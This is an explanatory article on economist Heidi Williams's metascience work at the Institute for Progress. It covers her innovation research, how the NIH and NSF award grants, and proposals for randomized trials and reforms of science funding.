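# Heidi Williams and evidence-based science funding at the Institute for Progress

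## Who Heidi Williams is and why she joined the Institute for Progress

Heidi Williams is an American economist at Dartmouth College who studies how public policy affects innovation. In June 2022 she became director of science policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C. There she works on how the US government funds research, especially through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science. Williams argues that these agencies should test how they award money and act on the results. Where possible, she wants them to use randomized trials, which assign people, proposals or programmes to different treatments by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment.

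Williams earned a degree in mathematics from Dartmouth in 2003, a master's in development economics from Oxford in 2004 and a doctorate in economics from Harvard in 2010, according to her Brookings Institution biography, *Heidi Williams*. She taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then at Stanford before returning to Dartmouth as a professor. In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation awarded her a fellowship, which includes a grant that recipients may spend on anything.

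### Her research on what gets invented

Williams's best-known study concerns the human genome. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private firm, Celera, were racing to sequence it. Genes that the public project sequenced first went straight into the public domain, while those that Celera sequenced first stayed under the firm's intellectual property for up to two years. During that time, outside researchers faced restrictions on using Celera's data, and some institutions had to pay substantial fees to see it. By the end of 2003, the public project had re-sequenced these genes too, and all of them were free to use. Because the two groups used different methods, which of them sequenced a given gene first was partly an accident. This gave Williams a quasi-experiment, which uses an accident of rules or timing in place of deliberate random assignment.

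She assembled data on roughly 28,000 genes, about 6 percent of which Celera had held, and counted the later scientific papers and commercial diagnostic tests for each. *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the early version of her study, reports that Celera's genes had 35 percent fewer publications between 2001 and 2009. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to be used in a diagnostic test, a large gap given that only 3 percent of all genes were.

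Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also followed the same genes as the restrictions ended, and compared genes that Celera had held for a long time with genes it had held only briefly. The results were similar. In the 2013 revision of *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), Williams put the loss of later research and products at 20 to 30 percent. She did not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera, since competition from the firm may have sped up the public project.

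In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Williams and Bhaven Sampat tested whether gene patents hold back research and found no quantitatively important effect. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and investment. Patented genes already looked more valuable before anyone had patented them, so the pair used two quasi-experiments to separate the effect of the patent from the quality of the gene. Their result is compatible with the earlier Celera result, which does not generalize to patents, because Celera controlled access to the data itself, whereas a patent application discloses what it claims.

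In the third study, on the direction of research, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) asked why companies develop so many drugs for late-stage cancer and so few for early-stage cancer or prevention (*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*). A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug firms usually file when they invent a compound, long before they can sell it, so each year of clinical trials shortens the period of protected sales. Trials that must show longer survival take longest in patients who are likely to live for many years, so the patent system rewards firms least for treating those patients. Corporate impatience would also discourage long trials. For example, of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a company funded the 3-year trial in advanced cancer, and the government's National Cancer Institute funded the 18-year trial in early cancer.

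The economists collected cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011. They counted nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread, about 10 percent of whom survive five years, and just over 6,000 for patients with localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom do. Fewer than 500 trials aimed at prevention. These counts alone prove little, because early-stage cancer might offer fewer scientific opportunities. But for some cancers, drug trials are allowed to use a surrogate endpoint, a measure other than survival, so they need not wait for patients to die. For those cancers, the economists found no tendency to neglect patients who live longer. They also found that long waits discouraged privately financed trials more than publicly financed ones.

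Budish and colleagues roughly estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life to such delays, worth some $89 billion at $100,000 a year. They could not tell how much of this loss came from patent rules and how much from corporate impatience, and changing patent terms would fix only the part due to patent rules. Williams did not blame the companies, given the incentives they face. "The public sector is more willing to invest in these long-term projects," she told Medical Xpress (2015). If so, such projects depend heavily on how public funders choose what to support.

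### How the NIH and the NSF award grants

Most NIH and NSF awards depend on peer review, in which outside scientists score proposals. The law requires it at the NIH, and NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process* describes a "dual review system." Staff assign each application to one of the agency's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, and to a study section, a committee made up mainly of scientists from outside the government. Three members write critiques. The committee then discusses the stronger applications, and its members score each from 1 (best) to 9. The NIH multiplies the average by ten, according to the University of Arizona's guide for applicants, so an average of 2.3 becomes a score of 23. Many applications also get a percentile. An application at the 12th percentile did worse than about 12 percent of the applications the same study section scored over the past year.

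An advisory council of scientists and members of the public then considers how the proposals fit the institute's priorities. Program staff draw up a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the final decision. A process chart from UC Davis Health shows one month for assigning an application and the next seven for the two levels of review. Applicants with good scores then submit more paperwork and wait for the last administrative checks. The money goes to the scientist's university or hospital, which administers it, and the NIH monitors the work through regular reports.

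In January 2026 the NIH abolished paylines, the cutoff scores that determined which applications its institutes and centers funded. About half of them had used paylines, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. In *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives*, a joint statement by 13 institute and center directors, Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) list what they weigh instead: scientific merit, the NIH's mission, the balance of the programme, the applicant's career stage, geography and the funds available. They concede that applicants may find it harder to judge their chances from a score. Jon Lorsch, the NIH's deputy director for extramural research, argued at an event summarised by NIH (2026) that the change makes peer review more important, because officials now read the whole review and not only the score. That may be true, but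 economists lose a natural quasi-experiment. They could compare what became of applications that fell just on either side of a payline, which were much alike except that only those on one side got the money.

The system is also strained by the number of applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 for the round that ends in January 2027, up from the previous record of 33,640. To cope, most study sections will discuss only 30 to 35 percent of them, instead of the usual half or so. The middle third won't be discussed but may still be funded.

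There is also a dispute over who should have the final say on grants. A proposed federal rule would require political appointees to check discretionary grants against the president's priorities. Roll Call's *Lawmakers bristle at Trump effort for tighter control of NIH* (2026) reports that Congress delayed the rule in a stopgap spending law that runs to mid-December 2026. The White House had also planned an executive order to tighten its control of NIH grants, but dropped it in September after senators objected, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026).

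The NSF gives its own staff more say in funding decisions. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a program officer, a staff member who knows the field, typically finds at least three outside experts to review a proposal. They judge its "intellectual merit" and its "broader impacts", or likely benefit to society. The program officer then recommends an award or a rejection, and may take a risk on an unusual idea or favour a promising new area. Before paying, the agency may check the budget and the recipient institution's finances. It aims to answer applicants within six months. In December 2025, after a 43-day government shutdown and deep staff cuts, the NSF lowered the minimum from three reviews to two. The staff memo, reproduced in the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* (2025), lets an NSF employee write one of the two if outside reviewers fail to deliver.

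Most of this system exists to judge plans. A project-based grant, such as the NIH's standard R01, pays for the specific aims in a scientist's proposal. A person-based grant, such as the NIH's R35, supports a scientist who may change direction while spending the money. The MacArthur Fellowship that Williams won is an extreme case because it requires no plan. Person-based grants should suit research whose course nobody can predict, while project-based grants give reviewers something definite to assess. It is hard to tell from past grants which kind yields better science. If R35 holders publish more important work than R01 holders, the reason may be their freedom, or the NIH may have chosen stronger scientists for the R35. Sampat and Williams faced the same problem when they studied patented genes.

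### Metascience and the Institute for Progress

These questions belong to metascience, which uses scientific methods to study how science is funded, organised and carried out. Economists had good reason to take it up, because they regard research as a source of long-run growth and the US government is the largest single funder of science in the world. Yet "we know surprisingly little" about how the design of that funding affects the results, according to the Institute for Progress' *Metascience* page. Economists also had suitable tools. Development economists had been running randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes for years, many of them through J-PAL, a research network that began at MIT. Others, including Williams, had learned to find quasi-experiments in administrative records. Science agencies hold many such records, covering both the applications they funded and those they turned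 down.

Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded the Institute for Progress (IFP) in 2021. Metascience is one of its five subjects, along with high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Its staff write reports, brief congressional offices and give technical help to federal agencies. IFP's *Team* page says that they judge themselves by "counterfactual policy impact", meaning policy changes that would not have happened without them, rather than by the number of papers they publish. Several economists who study science advise IFP as outside fellows, including Pierre Azoulay of MIT, Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University.

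IFP relies on philanthropy. It names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its supporters, and it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*, a grant record from October 2021, lists $2,215,000 over a year and a half for the new think tank. Open Philanthropy later recommended three more grants, worth $9,341,660 over three years. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists other early donors as of July 2022, including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave $480,000.

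Most of IFP's funding isn't tied to a particular project, so its staff are free to choose their own topics. But IFP has close links to its largest known backer, Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Caleb Watney, IFP's co-chief executive until 2026, is now Coefficient's managing director of public policy and still sits on IFP's board, according to the Institute for Progress' *Caleb Watney* page. Good Ventures, the foundation which funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, also supports a research group that Williams helps run at the NBER.

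IFP announced her appointment on 27 June 2022, when she was still at Stanford. According to the Institute for Progress' *Heidi Williams Joins IFP as Director of Science Policy* (2022), she would help develop a metascience policy agenda and put it into practice. She would continue her research on the government's role in supporting science while working directly with Congress and the federal science agencies. IFP wanted her to turn academic findings into recommendations that officials could act on, and to encourage agencies and private funders to use data and experiments more. This is her employer's account of why she came, but it fits her earlier papers, which had shown that the rules around research change what researchers do and that finding out how requires careful comparison.

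She kept her professorship and took on the IFP post alongside several others. She directs the NBER's Innovation Policy working group with Benjamin Jones and is lead editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. She is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings and works on contract as a research adviser to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what proposed laws would cost. She has also been a visiting scholar at Harvard Business School. In 2022 she and the economist Paul Niehaus became the first co-chairs of J-PAL's Science for Progress Initiative, which supports randomized trials of ways to fund science.

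Her title at IFP has since changed. Williams still called herself director of science policy on her website in April 2026, and IFP listed her that way in August. But her current Brookings biography, which is undated, lists her as a "distinguished metascience fellow" at IFP.

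## 2022: the case for randomized trials of science funding

In late 2022 Williams and Paul Niehaus, a development economist at the University of California, San Diego, published "Developing the science of science" in Works in Progress, an online magazine. They began with questions that research funders could not yet answer, such as whether to invite open applications or send scouts to find promising people, and how to weigh an applicant's track record against the proposal. They doubted that one answer would suit every field. They wanted funders to run experiments on their own methods, as aid organisations had learned to do.

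### The lesson from development economics

In the mid-1990s the economist Michael Kremer and his colleagues studied what helps children learn in rural Kenya. They worked with a local charity, ICS Africa, to give extra materials, such as textbooks and flip charts, to randomly chosen schools. Economists would normally have surveyed schools and looked for what the better ones had in common, and such surveys generally suggested that these materials raised test scores. But a school with more textbooks may also have richer parents or a better head teacher, and a survey cannot easily separate these causes. In the randomized trials, most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

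The finding led the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Kremer, to focus on teaching rather than materials. In a series of trials, children learned more when the Indian charity Pratham grouped them by what they already knew instead of by age. Banerjee, Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan also founded J-PAL, which made such trials routine. J-PAL estimates that programmes its researchers had evaluated later reached more than 540 million people, though this figure doesn't measure how much those people benefited.

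Niehaus and Williams also thought that a trial could protect officials who try something unusual, an argument they credited to Caleb Watney of IFP. An official who backs a risky idea gets little of the credit if it works and much of the blame if it fails, so the safe choice is to carry on as before. But if the official tests the idea in a trial, they can defend the trial as a way to learn whether the idea works, whatever the result.

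Their example was giving cash to poor families, which many people once thought foolish. In 1997 the Mexican government launched Progresa, which paid families who sent their children to school and took them for medical check-ups. It selected 506 rural communities and assigned 320 of them at random to receive the money at once. The other 186 had to wait and served as the comparison group for 18 months. School enrolment, medical visits and broader measures of education and health rose in the communities that got the money early. Several other countries then set up similar programmes.

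Giving cash with no conditions still seemed reckless to many donors. Niehaus and some fellow graduate students started a charity, GiveDirectly, to do it, and it has since run 20 trials and raised close to a billion dollars. Niehaus has a stake in crediting the trials, and nobody has run a trial to test whether trials persuade donors. Still, Progresa's design would be practical for science agencies, which could introduce a new review procedure in some committees a year before the others. Every committee would eventually get the procedure, and the agency could compare them in the meantime.

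### Why researchers need the funder's records

Economists who study a science funder from outside can see the grants it made and the papers and patents that followed, but they rarely see which projects scientists tried and never published, or which applicants were rejected. The rejected applicants are the natural comparison group. Niehaus and Williams therefore urged economists to work with funders, who hold these records and can also agree to a trial.

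To show what the records make possible, they cited a quasi-experiment on the NIH. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used the NIH's old paylines. They took a narrow band around each cutoff, where applications were probably about equally good, and compared the money a research area received with what it would have received if half of its applications in the band had succeeded.

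In their illustration, each grant costs $2 million and five applications on cell signalling in cancer fall within the band. The area's expected funding is $5 million, but only two of the five applications succeed, so it gets $4 million. Research on the physiology of tumours gets $1 million more than expected. If these differences are unrelated to an area's promise, researchers can attribute any extra patents that follow to the extra money.

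Niehaus and Williams reported that $10 million of NIH money leads to 2.3 more private-sector patents, the figure in the working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015). NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015) reported 3.1 from an earlier draft, and the journal version gave 2.7, or roughly one patent for every two to three grants. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the original grant was for. The study shows what economists can do with internal records, but it measures the effect of giving an area more money. An agency that wants to know whether to change its peer review needs a different comparison.

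### The Science for Progress Initiative

J-PAL launched the Science for Progress Initiative (SfPI) in November 2022 to pay for such comparisons. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Futures and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation backed it. Open Philanthropy gave $649,176 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab* (2022). In J-PAL's launch announcement, Williams likened the approach to medicine, where researchers run randomized trials to learn whether a drug works.

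J-PAL's rolling *Request for proposals* offers up to $500,000 for a full trial, $75,000 for a pilot and $10,000 for preparatory work, such as travel or negotiating access to data. Open Philanthropy's contribution would therefore cover little more than one full trial at the maximum amount. Applicants for a full trial must have a committed partner organisation and a calculation of how many grants or people the trial needs to include. SfPI aims to decide within two weeks, because a funder willing to cooperate may not stay willing for long. Few economists know both the economics of science and how to run a trial, so J-PAL's staff also help people who have never run one.

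SfPI was still inviting proposals in June 2026, but its main page, J-PAL's *Science for Progress Initiative*, lists no trials that the initiative has funded or finished. At the launch, Niehaus and Williams wrote in a post for J-PAL that they were planning a large survey of how American biomedical laboratories are run. A separate team at Harvard Business School was preparing a trial of management training for laboratories.

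One member of that team, Rembrand Koning, has since registered a trial with about 500 scientists in five West African countries. *Funding Opportunities and the Rate and Direction of Scientific Research* (Danquah, Jegede and Koning, 2025) describes a plan to invite them all to submit proposals to an online conference, but tell only some that a good proposal could win a grant. Reviewers who don't know which group a scientist is in would then score the proposals for novelty and likely impact. The public registration has no results yet and shows no connection to SfPI.

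### What agencies have learned from trials

Niehaus and Williams could already cite one government agency that had tested its own procedures. In 2014 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) set up a unit to help inventors who apply without a lawyer. Researchers assigned senior examiners at random to provide the help, according to the University of Washington (2025). USPTO (2022) reported that the help raised women's chances of getting a patent by 16.8 percentage points and men's by about 5, though not all of the effects were statistically significant. American women applying for the first time gained 23.5 points.

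*Closing the Gender Gap in Patenting* (Pairolero, Toole and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, attributed the difference mainly to women negotiating more successfully over changes to their applications. The trial shows that an agency can experiment on its own staff's work and learn something useful. But the patent office had an easy outcome to measure, since every application ends in a patent or a refusal, and it did not have to judge the quality of the inventions.

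The NIH examined a racial gap in its awards. Between 2000 and 2006, Black scientists were only 55 percent as likely as White scientists to win NIH funding, and advisers suggested testing whether reviewers would score applications differently if they didn't know who had written them. Hiding names can hurt some of the people it is meant to help, as happened under a French policy of anonymous job applications that Niehaus and Williams mentioned.

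*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 400 real R01 applications from Black scientists, 400 from White scientists matched to them by similar scores, and another 400 chosen at random from White scientists' applications. For each application, three reviewers read the original and three read a version without names or institutions, producing 7,155 reviews in total.

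On the NIH's scale, where lower is better, the original applications averaged 4.13 for Black scientists and 3.89 for the matched White scientists. With names hidden, the averages were 4.17 and 4.05. The gap roughly halved, but only because White applicants' scores got worse. The main test of whether hiding names affected the two groups differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), but a second test, using the randomly chosen White applicants, was significant.

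The NIH team offered two explanations. Famous names and institutions may have earned White applicants better scores than their proposals deserved. Or the applications may have made less sense without the names, because applicants had assumed reviewers would know who they were. In the second case, applicants would soon learn to write differently and the effect would fade. Reviewers could still name the applicant or the research group about a fifth of the time, and removing identifying details took staff 4 to 12 hours per application. On this evidence, hiding names does not improve Black applicants' scores, and whether it makes review fairer remains unclear.

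More recent experiments have mostly tested ways to speed up review. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tried distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, in one humanities call. Both the applicants and a conventional panel judged about 140 proposals. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, the method cut the time each person spent reviewing by about 60 percent, although each proposal got at least three times as much attention in total. The British government's main research funder also more than halved its review time in a trial of the method.

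Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) observed in *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* that the two groups of reviewers chose different proposals for funding, even though both gave most weight to originality. The experiment shows that distributed review saves individual reviewers time, but nobody yet knows which group picked the better research.

Other funders have experimented with lotteries. At the University of Leeds, Davies and Ingram (2025) tried drawing lots among applications of similar quality. Of 26 eligible applications, only six entered the draw and one won, far too few to compare results. Women's success rate rose by almost a quarter after a German foundation put a lottery before peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025). But that study compares the years before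 and after the change, so something else may have caused the rise.

The British Academy has gone further by awarding its small grants by lottery since 2023. Reviewers decide only whether an application is good enough, and a random draw picks the winners from those that are. More than 2,000 applications have entered the draw, according to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. Because chance alone decides which of these applications win, the academy can follow both groups of applicants to learn how a £10,000 grant affects a scholar's work. It is still collecting data on the outcomes.

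### How large a trial has to be

A trial can easily be too small to detect a real effect. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and 80 percent is a common target. Researchers also usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The NIH's trial of anonymous review had 70 percent power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Hiding the names shrank the gap by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so the uncertain result is unsurprising.

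An illustrative example shows how much depends on what a funder measures. Suppose that 5 percent of an agency's grants lead to a top-cited paper, and that a better way of choosing grants would raise this to 7.5 percent. With 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level, the number of grants needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

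where p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.075. The answer is about 1,470 grants per arm, or 2,940 in all. Now suppose the agency wants to know whether a new procedure cuts the average decision time by 20 days, when decision times have a standard deviation of 90 days. The formula becomes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (90 ÷ 20)²

which gives about 320 applications per arm.

The NIH receives about 55,000 research grant applications a year and funds about 11,000, according to *Blinding peer review* (Taffe 2021). It could run the trial of decision times with fewer applications than it receives in a week, but the trial of top-cited papers would need more than a quarter of the grants it awards in a year. A foundation that makes 100 grants a year would need 29 years to run that trial. If the new method raised the share of top-cited papers only from 5 to 6 percent, the trial would need about 8,150 grants per arm,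 which is more in total than the NIH awards in a year.

These figures apply only if the agency can assign each application separately. If it has to assign whole committees, it needs more applications, because those reviewed by the same committee tend to take a similar amount of time. With 60 applications per committee and a correlation of 0.05 between decision times within a committee, the trial of decision times would need about four times as many applications, or roughly 21 committees per arm. The NIH could still run such a trial, since it had about 180 standing committees when Azoulay and his co-authors studied it.

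### Can a trial measure good science?

The main objection to trials of science funding is that the greatest payoffs from research are slow, rare and hard to measure. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked through a hypothetical trial of lotteries at a British health funder, with benefit to patients as the outcome. Assuming a fairly large effect (0.4 standard deviations) and 90 percent power, the trial would need 264 funded projects, or 1,320 applications if one in five succeeds. A large funder with 180 suitable applications a year would take 7.3 years just to make the awards, and the results would arrive in about year 17.

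A funder can shorten the wait by measuring something that happens sooner, such as the time to a decision, the burden on reviewers or the range of people who apply. These things matter in themselves, but a faster method may also choose worse projects, and a trial that measures only speed won't reveal this. The objection about slow payoffs therefore still applies to the question funders care about most, which is whether a method chooses better projects. Slow payoffs are also a reason to start early, since the NIH will presumably still be making grants in 17 years. Stafford and colleagues estimate that running such a trial would cost perhaps £1 million, not counting the grants themselves, which the funder would have awarded anyway.

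Studying rare outcomes requires large samples. Several funders could pool their grants, but this is difficult because they have different rules and attract different applicants. Measuring outcomes is a bigger problem. Citations are easy to count, but a much-cited paper is not always important, and a panel of experts would have to follow the research for years to identify the exceptional advances. Some benefits also appear outside the field a grant was meant to support, as when NIH-funded research led to patents for other diseases. Scientists who are denied funding in one arm of a trial may also find money elsewhere, which reduces the difference between the arms.

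Merle Jacob, a professor of research policy at Lund University who reviewed the paper by Stafford and colleagues, called randomized trials "a solution in search of a problem." She wanted funders to decide what they were trying to fix before choosing a method. That is good advice, but it isn't an argument against trials themselves. A trial can help a funder with a clear problem, such as slow decisions or too few applications from young scientists. Too few breakthroughs is also a clear problem, but a funder may never have enough grants to test a solution to it.

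Some questions don't require a full trial. Stafford and colleagues suggest a "shadow experiment", in which a funder makes its decisions as usual but also records what another method would have chosen. Nobody's funding depends on the untested method, and the funder can compare the two decisions on every application, but it cannot learn how the unfunded projects would have turned out.

### Golden tickets

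Niehaus and Williams proposed a simple version of this for golden tickets. A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal even if the other reviewers scored it poorly. The idea is that committees favour proposals nobody objects to, and so miss unusual ones that a single expert can see are promising. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers golden tickets in one programme since 2017, and the NSF now plans trials. Niehaus and Williams suggested that agencies could compare golden tickets with ordinary review in a large experiment, but could begin by asking reviewers on the review form where they would spend a golden ticket if they had one. This would cost almost nothing and show how much golden tickets would change which projects are funded.

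They might be quite different. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) reports that 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals in one Swiss set had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. Wang also tested whether a lone enthusiast tends to be right. He took 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and supposed that the conference had room for 10 percent more papers than it accepted. He then compared how often other researchers cited the papers that different rules would have added.

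Papers with the highest average scores ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in the citation rankings than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing papers because one reviewer loved them worked about as well as a lottery. This seriously weakens the idea that a single high score reveals hidden quality, and it suggests a simple alternative for agencies: fund the next proposals on the list.

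Wang's study does not rule out that golden tickets could work. He studied conference papers rather than grants, could trace citations for only about 70 percent of them, and looked at average citations, whereas supporters hope for a few great successes. He also had to infer from the scores which papers reviewers would have used a ticket on. A reviewer who has only one ticket may save it for a proposal whose promise the scores don't capture, and answers to the question that Niehaus and Williams proposed would show which proposals those are.

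## 2023: proposals to Congress, the NIH and the NSF

In 2023 Williams went beyond the general case for experiments and gave Congress and the science agencies specific proposals. In May she introduced *Building a better NIH*, a collection of eight short papers that the Brookings Institution produced with IFP and the Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for better science funding.

Williams first cited two signs of trouble: the average age of lead scientists on NIH grants rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008, and lead scientists said grant paperwork took up 44 percent of their time. She was unsure whether the NIH should fund people or projects, and she presented the papers as the start of a conversation about practical reforms. The NIH's budget was about $47 billion, so a 1 percent gain in productivity would be worth roughly $470 million a year.

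### A permanent team for experiments

Myers (2023), in *Experimentation at NIH*, proposed that the agency appoint a chief economist to run randomized trials of its own methods. Outside economists can rarely afford large enough trials, because each grant costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The NIH has the money and the applicants, but it had never given anyone the job and so, Myers wrote, had never introduced a policy as an experiment. For example, its New Innovator Award has supported impressive projects since 2007, but nobody can tell whether they would have been funded without it.

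Individual NIH institutes could start more cheaply by bringing in academics on IPA assignments, which are temporary government posts for outside scholars. This would be flexible, but staff at each institute would have to find and manage the academics. A chief economist could coordinate trials across the agency and pool applicants from several institutes. Myers suggested testing whether longer grants lead scientists to change their plans for the better, which parts of the application the NIH could drop, and how best to combine reviewers' scores.

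Myers argued that trials would add no unnecessary risk, since chance already plays a large part in who gets a grant. This argument is incomplete because scientists may object to a trial that gives their rivals better terms, and they have blocked NIH reforms before. In 2017, after scientists protested, the agency dropped a plan to limit how much grant money one scientist could hold. Scientists also decide whether to apply, so a new rule may change who applies as well as who wins. Myers acknowledged this second problem and thought economists could handle it.

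Williams had made a similar proposal in *Drug Pricing Reforms Could Hurt Innovation* (2022), an Institute for Progress article written after Congress allowed Medicare to negotiate drug prices. To protect the incentive to develop drugs, she called for a $20 billion innovation fund, at least 12 years of market exclusivity for new branded drugs, and an NIH center to test ways of funding research.

Congress took up part of the idea in the spending law it passed in March 2024. According to the Good Science Project's *Metascience Reforms at NIH* (2024), the Senate committee urged the NIH, in the report behind the law, to examine how to create or empower a team for agency-wide experiments and to report back within a year. The senators mentioned lotteries and person-based grants but thought there was too little evidence to require either.

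### Does the NIH penalize risky research?

Many scientists believe that peer review penalizes risky research. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, tested this with 103,164 cycles of R01 and similar grants between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can compete to renew a grant when it ends, and Azoulay and his collaborators asked whether riskier grants were renewed less often. They calculated four measures of risk from the papers each grant had produced, and controlled for differences between the scientists, their institutions and the grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) updated the results in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*. The table shows how many percentage points lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth.

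| Sign of risk | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually good or bad results | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Work that overturns earlier findings | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| A change from the scientist's own past work | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Distance from what others in the field study | 6.1 | 4.0 |

These gaps are large. A drop of 9.5 percentage points means about a fifth fewer grants were renewed. But Azoulay had data only on funded grants, so he could not tell whether the NIH had rejected a renewal or the scientist had never applied for one. He also measured risk by results, so some committees may have been reacting to a project's failure rather than its risk.

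Some penalty may also be justified, since scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt gave two reasons to think the NIH goes too far. In the latest version of their paper, they found that the penalty tends to be larger for more novel research, where boldness may matter most. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also produced papers that later patents cited more often. This pattern would arise if committees held risky projects to a higher standard, but it doesn't show how the rejected projects would have turned out. Novelty itself was associated with a higher renewal rate, so reviewers don't seem to dislike new ideas as such.

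In the same Brookings collection, Franzoni and Stephan (2023) also concluded that risky research does worse at the NIH, though they acknowledged that the evidence measures risk only indirectly. They suspected that reviewers confuse a result's value with its likelihood. For example, a project with a 5 percent chance of a benefit worth 1,000 has an expected value of 50, while one with an 80 percent chance of a benefit worth 20 has an expected value of 16. A reviewer who prefers likely success will choose the second. Franzoni and Stephan wanted to test a review procedure that estimates expected value instead.

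Azoulay also proposed trials. The NIH could tell randomly chosen R01 holders to leave preliminary data out of their renewal applications, which might encourage them to start bolder projects. Some review panels could also try quadratic voting, which lets reviewers cast extra votes for a favourite proposal, though each additional vote uses more voting credits than the last.

He also wanted access to the NIH's records of rejected applications. Senator Bill Cassidy supported this in the Senate HELP Committee's May 2024 white paper, *NIH in the 21st Century*. Cassidy suggested a pilot to share application and review data securely with trusted researchers.

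### Letting the NIH skip outside review

Williams proposed three further reforms to Congress in an August 2023 Washington Post article. According to the Institute for Progress' copy of the article, *Funding Delays Are Slowing Scientific Progress* (2023), a scientist who applied to the NIH could wait up to 20 months for the money, and by then might have lost the chance to pursue an idea.

Williams first asked Congress to let the NIH make fast grants, which a funder decides in days or weeks with little or no outside review. The NSF already does this through two programmes, RAPID for urgent research and EAGER for untested ideas. Its staff assess the proposals themselves and make some awards within a month. In the early days of the covid pandemic, she wrote, this helped the NSF get money out much faster than the NIH. Fast Grants, a private programme, made decisions within two weeks.

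Skipping outside review saves time, but nobody has shown that staff choose equally good projects without it. Supporters often cite a survey that is evidence for fewer conditions on grants rather than faster decisions. In it, 78 percent of scientists with Fast Grants said they would change their research substantially if funders constrained them less. Speed matters most in an emergency, when a good project that starts a year late may be useless.

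Outside reviewers also make it harder for officials to favour friends or follow political orders. Worry that officials will do so has grown with the disputes over political control of grants since 2025. A low limit on the size of each award would reduce the danger. In *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, called competition with expert review the best way to award funds, but wanted program staff to have as much power over decisions as possible.

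Congress has not adopted this reform. The NSF already had the power to skip outside review and has used that power more widely. Since December 2025, it has not required outside review for conferences and workshops that cost up to $200,000, according to the staff memo that the University of Utah reproduced.

### Letting the NSF reject weak proposals early

Williams's first application to the NIH came back without a score because the agency didn't think it was promising enough for the committee to discuss. She thought the NSF should also be able to turn down weak proposals quickly. She wrote that Congress required the NSF to review every application fully, which presumably slowed down the better ones, but she didn't estimate how much time the change would save.

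Early rejection might save less time than Williams's comparison suggests. Reviewers have already written their critiques by the time an NIH committee sets an application aside, so only the committee saves time. To spare reviewers as well, NSF staff would have to reject proposals on their own judgement. According to Monmouth University, they can already return a proposal without review if it doesn't fit the call or lacks content that reviewers need. Letting them reject more would risk losing unusual ideas that look weak at first, which golden tickets are supposed to rescue.

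In December 2025, the NSF moved partway toward what Williams had asked for. It cut the minimum number of reviews, which let program officers decline a proposal with less outside advice. McKenzie (2026) reported in *NSF changes grant review requirements* that the agency wanted to reduce the burden on its staff. The NSF made the change without the new law she wanted, and there is no sign that her article prompted it.

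### Funding people instead of projects

Williams's third proposed reform was to give a larger share of funding to person-based grants. A scientist who waits 20 months for a five-year grant will be working from a plan that is almost seven years old by the time the grant ends. Williams had more flexibility as a junior professor, when a Sloan Research Fellowship let her spend money on whichever of her ideas looked best. She suggested that the agencies pilot more awards like the NIH's R35 and the NSF's Alan T. Waterman Award.

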